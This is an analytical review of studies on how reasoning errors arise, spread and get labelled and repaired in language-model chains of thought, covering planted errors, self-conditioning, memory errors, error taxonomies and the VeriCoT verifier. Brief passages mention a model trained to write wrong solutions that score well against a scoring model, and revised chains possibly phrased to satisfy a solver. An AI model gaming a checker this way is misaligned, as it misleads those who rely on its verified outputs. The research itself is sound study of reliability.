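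The final answer alone may not show how far an error spread. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of the population that owns at least four is 7.2%. The planted mistake changes 24% to 20%. From that figure, the model correctly calculates 6%, which isn't one of the answer options, and then chooses 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that it picked the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have been right, and the experiment would have recorded no effect even though the error had spread to the last step.

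Jia and Mu's figures for hard tasks are also probably too high. When people labelled a random sample of the continuations, errors had spread in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. In many of the cases where the labels differed, the answer was right but the program had failed to recognise it. The benchmarks stayed in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

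A model can also get a hard question wrong without any planted error. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off unaltered chains three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, and counted only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Chains that had reached the right answer reached it again in 45.0% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. Some of the wrong answers that Jia and Mu attribute to a planted error might therefore have occurred anyway. Words from the planted step did reappear more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that many of the models were following it. Replacing the step with a harmless rewording instead of an error would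 show how many.

### Natural errors

A planted error usually interrupts a problem that the model can solve, while a model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong calculation at the start of a model's thinking and checked both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer. In one case, 3 + 4 = 6 led to a conclusion of $20 in the thinking, but the final answer was the correct $18. On grade-school problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output recovered silently like this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error more often, in 42.7% of cases on the grade-school problems and 81.9% on competition problems.

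Phan and colleagues think that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because silent recovery also occurred on new problems that the models couldn't have memorised, and when the question was hidden so that the final answer had to rely on the flawed thinking. But the thinking may have contained the numbers from the problem, in which case the model could have redone the sum correctly without detecting the mistake.

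When no error was planted, models very rarely reached a right answer after wrong thinking. Phan and colleagues give a recovery rate of 1.9% for one model and less than 1% in every other case, but these are shares of all problems, and in the great majority the thinking was right. Among cases where the thinking was wrong, recovery ranges from zero to about 11%. These percentages rest on few cases, but they are far below the 55% to 78% for planted errors. So a model's success with planted errors is a poor guide to how often it will recover from its own.

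Iwase and colleagues' experiment also covers natural errors. When a chain had ended in a wrong answer, rewriting its last quarter led to the same wrong answer in 14.0% to 61.7% of cases. Wrong answers recurred less often than right ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. This means that in many wrong chains, the first three quarters had not yet determined the answer.

The models didn't necessarily recover in all the other cases. The new answer could be a different wrong one, or the original error may have been in the part that Iwase and colleagues cut off. The latter would often be the case if errors come late, as they did in the GridPuzzle chains. Locating the first error in each chain and cutting just after it would give a direct estimate of *r* for natural errors.

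### Errors that cause new errors

In all these experiments, the harm comes from later steps that use a wrong result. A wrong statement can also make a model produce new errors that don't follow from it.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this with 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and when asked separately, GPT-4 said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since all these claims were false, a tendency to answer "No" would also raise these figures.

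In this case the wrong conclusion came first, and the model made up a premise to support it. Some hallucinated premises may therefore result from commitment to an earlier conclusion rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge. Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. The error rate fell to zero for questions about US senators, at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flight connections. But when GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

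Sinha and colleagues found a related effect over many turns, which they call *self-conditioning*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half of its runs.

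Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Inherited errors therefore didn't count, and a fall in accuracy meant the model was making more new ones. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no mistakes, so length was part of the cause. Length had almost no effect on very large models, but past errors still made them less accurate.

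In self-conditioning, each error makes the next one more likely, which breaks the independence assumption in the opposite direction from recovery. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and another wrong sum fits a text that is already full of them.

Qwen3 models that thought before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models try to complete the task correctly rather than produce a likely continuation. But the thinking from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and the models' new thinking did not refer to their previous answers. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think first, so the missing context may explain the result as much as the training does.

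Thinking also made much longer tasks possible. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Under the simple compounding formula, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions. The kind of step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote down and increased by 1 at each step held up where Sinha and colleagues' running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total also required.

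### Errors kept in memory

An error normally disappears when the conversation ends. But many assistants keep notes on their users between conversations, and a mistake in those notes can become a premise much later.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that their swimming class is on Thursday, when it is on Tuesday. The mistake can persist if the assistant saves the wrong day in its memory, or if the user accepts it and asks what to pack on Thursday. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in the third turn of simulated conversations and followed it for 12 more turns. To separate the two routes, they ran each conversation in four versions, with the error in the memory, in the material that prompted the user's next question, in both, or in neither. The assistants were two 7-billion-parameter models, and a larger model played the user.

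When the error entered through both memory and the user's questions, it appeared in the assistant's next reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for one model, and 64 points more often for the other. Twelve turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points, though this drop may simply reflect the conversation moving to other subjects. When Xiao and colleagues asked directly about the fact, the error came back more often and for longer. Memory had a stronger and more lasting effect than the user's questions.

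How long an error lasted in memory depended on the memory's design. The error gradually faded in a system that rewrote its notes after every turn, but it remained throughout in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry and looked up the three most relevant. The design almost guarantees the second result, since nothing in that system removes an old entry, but a stored error does harm only when the system retrieves it.

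In a further test, Xiao and colleagues repaired the conversation three turns after the error. Restoring the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. An assistant that apologises for a mistake but leaves it in its memory may therefore repeat it. The researchers had a clean version of each conversation to restore from, but a real assistant would first have to find the error in its memory. They also included only conversations in which the false statement had reached the memory, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary mistake is stored there.

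## Comparing error counts across benchmarks

In the grid puzzles, three quarters of the wrong premises were earlier wrong conclusions. A 2025 study of riddles used nearly the same labels but found a share of at most one fifth. Models may carry forward far fewer errors when they solve riddles, but it is more likely that the two studies counted differently. Such differences in counting make almost any ranking of results from different studies unreliable.

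### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions by hand. Each version looks like the original but changes a number, a condition or some other detail, so that the familiar answer is wrong. "Phantom recall" is their name for what happens when a model gives the familiar answer anyway. They report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, they compared a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" model from each of three companies:

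| Thinking model | Non-thinking model | Solved only by the thinking model | Solved only by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3: 59.7% | GPT-4o: 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

Five small open models solved between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen). All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

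In one riddle, a condemned murderer must choose between a room full of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are safe because they must be dead. In an altered version, the lions have gone without food for only three days. One model still chose the lions, on the grounds that they can't survive that long. It copied the three days correctly, so the error was its false premise about lions, which it apparently made up to support the answer it remembered from the original riddle.

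In another puzzle, the models changed the problem. Three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. They all go the same way, so the chance of a head-on collision is 0. Models from all three companies answered 3/4, which is right for the original puzzle, where each ant picks a direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

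A person might do the same, because the altered phrase looks like a misprint. In another puzzle, a bridge is the only way across a river, yet a dog crosses without using it. The intended answer, that the dog stayed dry because it is bald, doesn't resolve the contradiction. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the puzzles' wording rather than from memory.

### Five faults in nearly equal shares

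To find out where the reasoning failed, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 chains, 10 from each of the five small open models. They used the GridPuzzle classification but renamed its categories. The third column below gives the lowest and highest share among the models, and the last column gives the GridPuzzle totals for comparison.

| Fault | GridPuzzle label | Share of premise faults, Phantom Recall | Share of premise faults, GridPuzzle |
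|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 2 and 5 | 24–27% | 10% |
| Unsupported assumption | 3 | 21–23% | 3% |
| Evidence misrepresentation | 1 | 18–22% | 8% |
| Cascading error | 4 | 17–20% | 75% |
| Faulty postulate | 6 | 13–15% | 4% |

A spread in the error counts could easily be noise. Llama's failed chains averaged 5.0 steps, so 10 of them would have about 50 steps. Roughly a third of the steps contained an error, which leaves at most about 20 wrong premises to classify. If a fault's true share were 20%, its share in a sample of 20 would fall between 5% and 35% about 95% of the time.

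But noise can't explain why the five models' percentages are so close. With samples this small, chance alone should make them differ by ten points or more on most faults, but they never differ by more than four. The percentages probably rest on more chains than the paper describes, or contain a mistake. The paper has at least one misprint nearby. It gives the share of "consequential errors" among wrong conclusions as 5–38%, but the other two types reach at most 38% and 29%, so the three shares for a model with 5% would add up to at most 72%. The lower figure was probably meant to be 35%.

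Insufficient evidence is the most common error and faulty postulates the least common for all five models, which may be a real pattern. However, GPT-4o labelled every model's chains with the same prompts, so the order could instead come from how GPT-4o labels errors.

The prompts may also explain the low share of cascading errors. One has GPT-4o compare each premise only with "the provided context". If that context is the puzzle alone, GPT-4o can detect that a premise is unsupported but not that it came from an earlier mistake. Shorter chains are a less convincing explanation, because Qwen's failed chains averaged 51.1 steps, ten times as many as Llama's, yet its share of cascading errors was within three percentage points of Llama's.

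Under the same prompt, GPT-4o must assume that the premise is true when it judges the conclusion. Taken literally, this instruction would make every inherited error a case of "fortuitous correctness", the classification's term for a right conclusion from a wrong premise. For example, the conclusion that the third room is safe would count as right because it follows from the wrong premise that starving lions die within three days. GPT-4o can't have followed the instruction consistently, because it often used the separate label for conclusions that are wrong because of a wrong premise.

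None of the five labels covers phantom recall itself. The false fact about lions could count as an unsupported assumption or a misrepresentation, and the change to the ants' directions is a misrepresentation. The shares therefore don't show how often a remembered puzzle caused the error.

### ROSCOE and REVEAL

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) drew up one of the first general lists of reasoning errors, mainly to test a set of automatic scores for reasoning chains. Five experts then looked for these errors in 965 chains, most written by GPT-3. The problems to be solved covered arithmetic, reading comprehension and common sense.

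| Error type | Meaning | Chains with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The chain lacks something that the answer needs | 396 |
| Factuality | A detail contradicts the problem | 165 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't follow | 159 |
| Redundancy | True information that the answer doesn't need | 86 |
| Commonsense | An error of general knowledge | 85 |
| Grammar | Faulty or unnatural language | 31 |
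| Hallucination | Irrelevant or wrong information that is not in the problem | 27 |
| Repetition | A step repeats an earlier one | 10 |
| Arithmetic | A miscalculation | 10 |

ROSCOE separates distorted facts (factuality errors) from invented ones (hallucinations). GridPuzzle later merged the two under label 1. ROSCOE's example of a factuality error changes the name of the person who caught ten fish. In its example of a hallucination, two people who ordered vegetarian meals eat two ounces of meat.

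The boundary between premises and inferences is less clear. In the example of a commonsense error, Jordan's two children need ten nappy changes a day and his wife does half of them. The model adds her five to the ten and calculates fifteen for Jordan. It should have subtracted, so this is a bad inference rather than a gap in general knowledge. If the experts followed this example, many of the 58 commonsense errors in the arithmetic problems may be bad inferences too.

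ROSCOE also has no label for inherited errors. The experts had to judge the arithmetic of each step without counting mistakes carried over from earlier steps.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) separated facts from inferences more strictly. Its dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps from three language models. An "attribution" step introduces a fact that needs an outside source, a "logic" step infers something from earlier steps, and a few steps do both. Annotators compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. They judged each logic step as if the stated facts were true. For example, if a chain puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, the conclusion that Texas has more people is logically correct, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

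The paragraphs fully supported 43.8% of the attribution steps, and 87.5% of the logic steps were correct. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that language models have more trouble with facts than with logic.

That is probably right, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Another 38.6% of the attribution steps were "unsupported", meaning only that the paragraphs neither confirmed nor contradicted them. When the researchers checked 40 of these steps, 21 were true. If that rate holds for the rest, at least 64% of the attribution steps were true. The estimate is rough because the researchers took ten steps from each of four collections of questions, and one collection consists of estimates designed to be hard to look up.

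REVEAL leaves the correctness of a logic step undefined if it follows an incorrect one, so its counts also exclude inherited errors. These errors still made some steps hard to label. Among 52 logic steps on which the annotators could not agree, 15 involved an invalid inference in an earlier step.

### What the labels can record

The table below sorts the labels of eight studies by where the premise came from and what is wrong with it. A dash means the study has no label for that kind of premise. If a row repeats a label, the study counts those cases together.

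| Study | Problem miscopied or misread | Earlier step wrong | Outside fact false | Assumption unsupported | Premise invented | Premises insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridPuzzle | 1 | 4 | – | 3, 6 | 1 | 2, 5 |
| Phantom Recall | Evidence misrepresentation | Cascading error | – | Unsupported assumption, faulty postulate | Evidence misrepresentation | Insufficient evidence |
| Civil procedure | Misinterpretation, factual hallucination | Final answer only | – | Misinterpretation | Factual hallucination | Misinterpretation |
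| Premise-augmented chains | Native | Inherited | Native | Native | Native | Native |
| TruthQuest | False statement reproduction, misunderstanding truth and lies | – | – | Assuming statements to be true | Unjustified conclusion | – |
| Graph colouring | Invented edge | – | – | – | Invented edge | – |
| ROSCOE | Factuality | – | Commonsense | – | Hallucination | Missing step |
| REVEAL | – | – | Contradictory, partially attributable, unsupported | – | Unsupported | Logically incorrect |

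Only GridPuzzle, Phantom Recall and the premise-augmented chains have labels for an inherited error at any step. The civil procedure benchmark has a label for a conclusion "from false premises" only for the final answer, so if a model misreads a rule in its second step and applies the misreading in the third and fourth, the annotators may count three misinterpretations.

Only ROSCOE and REVEAL have a label for false outside facts. In the premise-augmented chains, these count as native errors, as do most other faults. The remaining studies have no such label, which matters for riddles but seldom otherwise, because most of their problems supply the information the model needs.

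A dash means that the benchmark has no label for that error, not that the error is rare. TruthQuest, for example, has no label for inherited errors, although a model that mistakes a knight for a knave will usually get other characters wrong as a result. Those errors either go uncounted or end up under another label.

### How far labellers agree

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between a language model and people |
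|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Krippendorff's alpha 0.49 for attribution, 0.46 for logic | – |
| Civil procedure | Average Cohen's kappa 0.82, on 10 chains | GPT-4o found 87% of the faulty steps |
| Phantom Recall | 89–93% of labels the same | 71% |
| GridPuzzle | Annotators resolved their differences together | About 86% of steps, on 20 chains |

These figures measure different things. Alpha and kappa correct for chance agreement, while a plain percentage doesn't. The 87% covers only faulty steps, so it leaves out false alarms.

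Percentage agreement can also hide disagreement about errors, because most steps are easy to label. In Phantom Recall, 63% to 70% of the steps were either sound or restatements. If GPT-4o labelled all of those correctly, it could reach 71% agreement with people overall while agreeing on as few as 3% to 22% of the faulty steps. The true figure is probably higher, but we can't infer that from the 71% alone. The same calculation for GridPuzzle, where about 69% of steps were free of errors, gives at least 54% agreement on the faulty steps, if the 20 chains were typical.

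People also find it harder to judge whether a step is right than to describe what it does. Annotators who labelled the function of each step for *ReasoningFlow* reached an alpha of 0.89, far above either of REVEAL's figures. The tasks and texts were different, so the comparison is loose. Jacovi and colleagues also excluded the 18% of chains with the strongest disagreement before calculating their shares, so those shares describe the clearer cases.

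Changing the language model that labels reasoning steps can more than double the error count. Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain each error as well as label it, because it often confused misinterpretations with the other two premise faults when asked for a label alone. They then gave the same prompts to Gemini 1.5 Flash. On reasoning chains from Mistral-7B, Gemini caught about 78% of the faulty steps but passed only about 21% of the sound ones. People had found faults in 41 of these 135 steps (30%). GPT-4o flagged 48 (36%), and Gemini's rates imply that it flagged about 107 (79%).

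Convincing errors are also a problem, because agreement measured on obvious errors doesn't carry over to them. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model that scored the correct solution higher in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. They then trained another model to write wrong solutions that score well. In the example they print, the wrong solution scores 3.34 and the correct one 3.21. Ordinary errors don't come from a model trained this way, but some may be just as plausible.

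### Three rankings from one set of labels

Even if every label were correct, a comparison of error counts would still depend on what they are divided by. The students labelled 30 of the civil procedure chains from each of four models. The table shows their misinterpretation labels counted in three ways, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Misinterpretations | Share of all steps | Share of premise error labels | Per chain |
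|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 | 27.5% of 109 (1st) | 96.8% of 31 (1st) | 1.00 (2nd) |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 23.0% of 135 (2nd) | 75.6% of 41 (4th) | 1.03 (1st) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29 | 20.0% of 145 (3rd) | 90.6% of 32 (3rd) | 0.97 (3rd) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25 | 16.9% of 148 (4th) | 92.6% of 27 (2nd) | 0.83 (4th) |

Mistral ranks first, second or last for misinterpretations, depending on whether they are counted per step, per chain or as a share of all errors. GPT-4-turbo had the fewest misinterpretations per step, but they made up nearly all of its errors. Mistral's share is lower because it made ten other errors, six of them factual hallucinations. A model could therefore improve its result on this measure by making more factual errors. The differences per chain are so small that changing a single label could reverse the order of the first two models.

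The choice matters just as much for GridPuzzle. The 2,493 inherited premises make up 75% of the wrong premises but only 10% of all steps. Steps with an inherited premise account for 33% of the wrong conclusions.

The studies' published shares have different denominators. Tyagi and colleagues give shares of all steps, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give shares of premise faults. The graph-colouring figures are shares of one kind of wrong answer. ROSCOE counts chains, so a chain with five invented facts counts once. REVEAL has one denominator for facts and another for inferences.

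### What counts as a step, and as wrong

Studies with the same denominator may still define a step differently. In the civil procedure study, the step that GPT-4o flagged, about Marla's "somewhat ambiguous" intent, is three sentences long. Under GridPuzzle's definition, each sentence would be a separate step, and at most one of them contains the disputed statement. The share of faulty steps in the passage would fall from 100% to at most 33%, though the reasoning is the same.

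The studies also apply different tests of truth. One unsupported step in REVEAL relied on ACM standing for the Association for Computing Machinery, which is true but wasn't in the Wikipedia paragraphs. ROSCOE would accept this fact if it were relevant. Under the Phantom Recall prompt, which forbids outside knowledge, the fact would count as an error unless it was in the puzzle.

The models also differ, from GPT-3 in ROSCOE to the reasoning models of early 2025 in the graph-colouring study. Because the studies use different models, labels and problems, their percentages don't show whether newer models make a different mix of errors.

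### Separating reading from reasoning by experiment

None of the eight studies labels steps from 2026 models. Some newer experiments separate faulty premises from faulty inferences by changing the model's input or task and comparing the scores, without labelling steps.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, did this with translated mathematics problems. A model first solves a problem in English, then reads it in another language but reasons in English, and finally reads and reasons in the other language. The drop from the first score to the second measures trouble with reading the problem, and the drop from the second to the third measures trouble with reasoning in that language. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, which solved 94.6% of the problems in English:

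| Language | Reads it, reasons in English | Reads it and reasons in it |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

In Telugu, nearly all of the lost points come from reasoning. In Swahili, the model loses 23 points in reading and another 50 in reasoning. The method doesn't separate the two perfectly, because a program translated the problems and may have introduced mistakes, and a model that reasons in Swahili may also restate the problem wrongly. But it doesn't require judging individual steps, and it always measures errors over the same set of problems.

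In more recent models, noticing a bad premise and reasoning well from good ones also seem to be partly separate skills. Among the 2026 models that Yang and Wang tested, the better problem-solvers were not always better at rejecting impossible engineering problems. Huang and colleagues' models failed at asking for missing facts but could reason from those facts once they had them.

### Patterns that hold up

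Comparisons within one study are the safest, because the problems, labels and judge stay the same. In GridPuzzle, 6.7% of GPT-4's steps had a wrong premise, compared with 23.7% of Mistral's. GPT-4's steps were also sounder than Mistral's in the civil procedure study. Gaps of this size would remain even if many steps were mislabelled.

Inherited errors are common in both of the larger studies that record them. In GridPuzzle, about 20% of the wrong conclusions followed correctly from an earlier wrong result. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the figure was 49%, but this includes chains in which GPT-4o had inserted an error and rewritten the later steps to fit, so the share in ordinary chains could be well below half. Phantom Recall's low figure is weak evidence against inherited errors being common, given how its prompts handle earlier steps.

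The evidence is weaker that insufficient premises are the most common fault apart from inheritance. They make up 39% of the faults that aren't inherited in GridPuzzle and about 31% in Phantom Recall. Missing steps were also the most common error in ROSCOE. But in GridPuzzle, the two small models had more hallucinations than insufficient premises. Labellers can also easily describe a step with insufficient premises as bad reasoning from a true premise.

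The most useful pattern is that the kind of error varies with whether the problem supplies the facts. When it does, models mostly go wrong in interpreting them or drawing conclusions. In GridPuzzle, most of the wrong conclusions were drawn from correct premises, and the students who labelled the civil procedure chains found far more misinterpretations than factual hallucinations. When models must supply the facts themselves, as in REVEAL, they get the facts wrong more often than the logic. Each of these comparisons was made within a single study, so differences between studies matter less.

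Graph colouring is an exception. The prompt lists every edge, yet invented edges could account for most of some models' false "uncolourable" answers. A list of about twenty nearly identical items may be harder to keep track of than five clues or a passage of law, but no study has compared them directly.

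## Checking and repairing premises according to their origin

A checker can use a premise's origin to work out where to look for the correct version. The same false number may need different repairs in two chains of reasoning. If the model miscopied the number, the right one is in the prompt. If it miscalculated the number three steps earlier, correcting only the sentence where someone noticed it leaves the bad calculation in place.

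### Four tests and a library fine

A premise borrowed from the problem statement can be checked against that statement. A derived premise has to be traced back to the first step that went wrong, and then that step and everything that depends on it must be redone correctly. A fact from outside the problem has to be looked up in a source other than the chain. An assumption needs a step in the chain that discharges it. If there is none, the assumption must be dropped or stated in the answer as a condition.

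No test directly identifies a premise that has no source, so a checker can recognize one only when the other tests fail to find where it came from. A checker therefore often learns a premise's origin only by running the tests. None of the four tests will find a premise that is true but insufficient to support the conclusion, because that requires checking the inference.

Suppose Nadia borrows a library book on 26 February 2027 for 14 days and returns it on 20 March. The fine is 20 cents a day. The book was due on 12 March, so it was 8 days late and she owes $1.60. A model writes this instead:

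| Step | What the model writes | Doubtful premise and its origin | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fine is 25 cents a day | The rate, from the problem | The problem gives 20 cents |
| 2 | February 2027 has 29 days, so the book was due on 11 March | The length of February, from outside | A calendar gives 28 days |
| 3 | She returned it on 20 March, 9 days late | The due date, from step 2 | The subtraction is right, and the error is in step 2 |
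| 4 | Assuming that Sundays are free, she pays for 8 days | Free Sundays, an assumption | The chain never discharges it, and the problem mentions no exception |
| 5 | 8 × 0.25 = 2.00 | The rate and the number of days, from steps 1 and 4 | The multiplication is right, and the errors are in steps 1, 2 and 4 |

Correcting only the rate gives 8 × 0.20 = 1.60, which is the right answer. But the chain still contains a false premise about February and an unsupported rule about Sundays, whose effects cancel out. Correcting February too makes the book 8 days late, the Sunday rule makes one of those days free, and the answer becomes 7 × 0.20 = 1.40, so a correct repair has made the answer wrong. The answer returns to 1.60 only when the Sunday rule is also removed. The final answer is therefore a poor measure of whether a repair has worked, although most studies of repair rely on it.

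### Warning the model about its errors

The easiest way to use a classification of errors is to put it in the prompt. Three of the studies that classified errors tried this, all with models from 2025 or earlier.

Tyagi and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on the 60 smallest GridPuzzle puzzles using five prompting methods. They wrote warnings based on their analysis of the models' errors and added them to the prompts.

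| Method | What the model does | Puzzles solved (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Solves the puzzle step by step | 12 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan, then follows it | 9 |
| Self-correct | Solves, then verifies and refines its solution | 10 |
| Self-discover | Chooses suitable ways of reasoning from a list, then applies them | 13 |
| Feedback-Learning | Solves after reading about the main errors and how to avoid them | 10 |
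| Program-of-Thought | Writes a program, which a language model then carries out | 10 |

Differences of one to three puzzles could easily be chance. The trial also ran Self-discover and the other established methods only with the warnings, so Self-discover's extra puzzle might be due to the method, the warnings or neither. Feedback-Learning comes closest to a test of the warnings alone, and it solved two fewer puzzles than the baseline.

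Mishra and colleagues separated the two on their civil procedure questions. They ran four methods with and without definitions of the error types:

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, without | Gemini 1.5 Flash, with | Llama-3-8B, without | Llama-3-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 63.3% | 64.5% | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 59.2% | 62.1% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| Self-Correct | 61.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
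| Self-Discovery | 64.5% | 63.3% | 47.4% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 4 points. On 175 questions, the gains were two to seven more correct answers, and the two losses were two or three fewer. Mishra and colleagues attribute Gemini's losses to self-doubt. This is plausible, since a model given a list of errors to look for may wrongly find some in a correct solution.

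These gains are also small compared with other variation in the study. Llama-3-8B scored 45.1% in the main evaluation and 53.7% here, on the same questions and apparently with the same basic method. Some other difference in the set-up, perhaps the wording of the prompt, changed its accuracy by more than twice the largest gain from the definitions. The researchers wrote the definitions in three styles, but the table has only one figure for each method. If that figure is the best of the three, the gains are partly due to selection.

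Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got the largest improvements in *Phantom Recall*. Their prompt used prohibitions instead of definitions, telling the models not to use external knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. All five open models then solved more of the 149 altered puzzles, with gains from 4.7 points for Llama (30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points for InternLM (26.8% to 36.9%).

The two prohibitions probably don't explain all of this, because the same prompt also banned commentary and required the reply to be a single data object in a fixed format. The paper describes two ways of scoring answers, one by a language model and one by exact match with the expected text. Under exact match, a model would gain points just by leaving out commentary. The ban on external knowledge is also odd, because solving the lion riddle requires knowing something about lions.

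All three trials measured whether answers were right, but none measured whether the faults named in the prompt became rarer. A better experiment would add one warning at a time and count the faults it names. For the warning against assumptions, for example, it would count the unsupported assumptions in the chains. It would also need a control prompt with an irrelevant warning of the same length, since any extra instruction might change how carefully a model works.

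A general warning also leaves the model to find the faulty step by itself. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Gladys Tyen and others, which found that language models are poor at finding reasoning errors but good at correcting them once told where the errors are. If so, telling a model where its error is would help more than giving it a list of error types.

### Making every premise explicit

A bad premise has to be written out in the chain before anyone can locate it. Zhan Ling and colleagues introduced an early system for this in 2023 called Natural Program, a format for writing deductions in ordinary language. It breaks the checking of an argument into smaller checks, one for each step. A language model still judges whether each step is consistent.

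Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, gave most of that judgement to a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Their system, VeriCoT, handles each step of a chain as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it can't, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the formula conflicts with what the chain has established so far. If it does, the step is a "contradiction".
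3. If there is no conflict, the solver checks whether the formula already follows. If it does, the step joins the established statements.
4. If it doesn't follow, a language model looks for the missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense, and translates them. The solver then tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is that children aged 18 or under who live with a parent qualify. For this step, VeriCoT finds a stronger rule in the source document, which covers everyone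 under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows with no further premises.

The result lists each premise with its origin, so a reader knows which ones to compare with the document and which to judge by general knowledge. But the verdict on a step depends on which premises the model supplies. If the chain had contained "at most 15", the solver would find the step unsupported, because the premise about ages only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. Feng and colleagues write that this premise would contradict the step, but the solver would need a second premise to find a contradiction, that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one.

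Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and translated the chains for three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small artificial sets of rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions on tax law. The fourth row below is derived from the published figures, and the two rows on revision are for the version that used only the solver's feedback.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
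|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed with no premises added | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that passed with premises added | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains that passed after revision | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
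| Right answers after revision | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The first two rows suggest that written chains of reasoning hardly ever include everything they rely on. Almost none passed before VeriCoT added the missing premises, and most still failed afterwards, usually because a step was ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues call a passed check a strong predictor of a right answer. This is true for ProofWriter, where chains that passed were right far more often than chains that failed, but the difference is only about four points on BioASQ and about eight on SARA. On those two datasets, a failed check is weak evidence about the answer. The step may be false, or the system may only have failed to translate it or find the rule behind it.

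When a chain failed, the researchers showed the model the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and asked it to revise. Many more chains then passed, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either direction. The revised chains may be better justified, which has some value in law and medicine even if the answer stays the same. The model may also have learned to phrase its steps in ways the solver accepts. We can't distinguish these possibilities from pass rates, but human experts could by reading the chains before and after revision.

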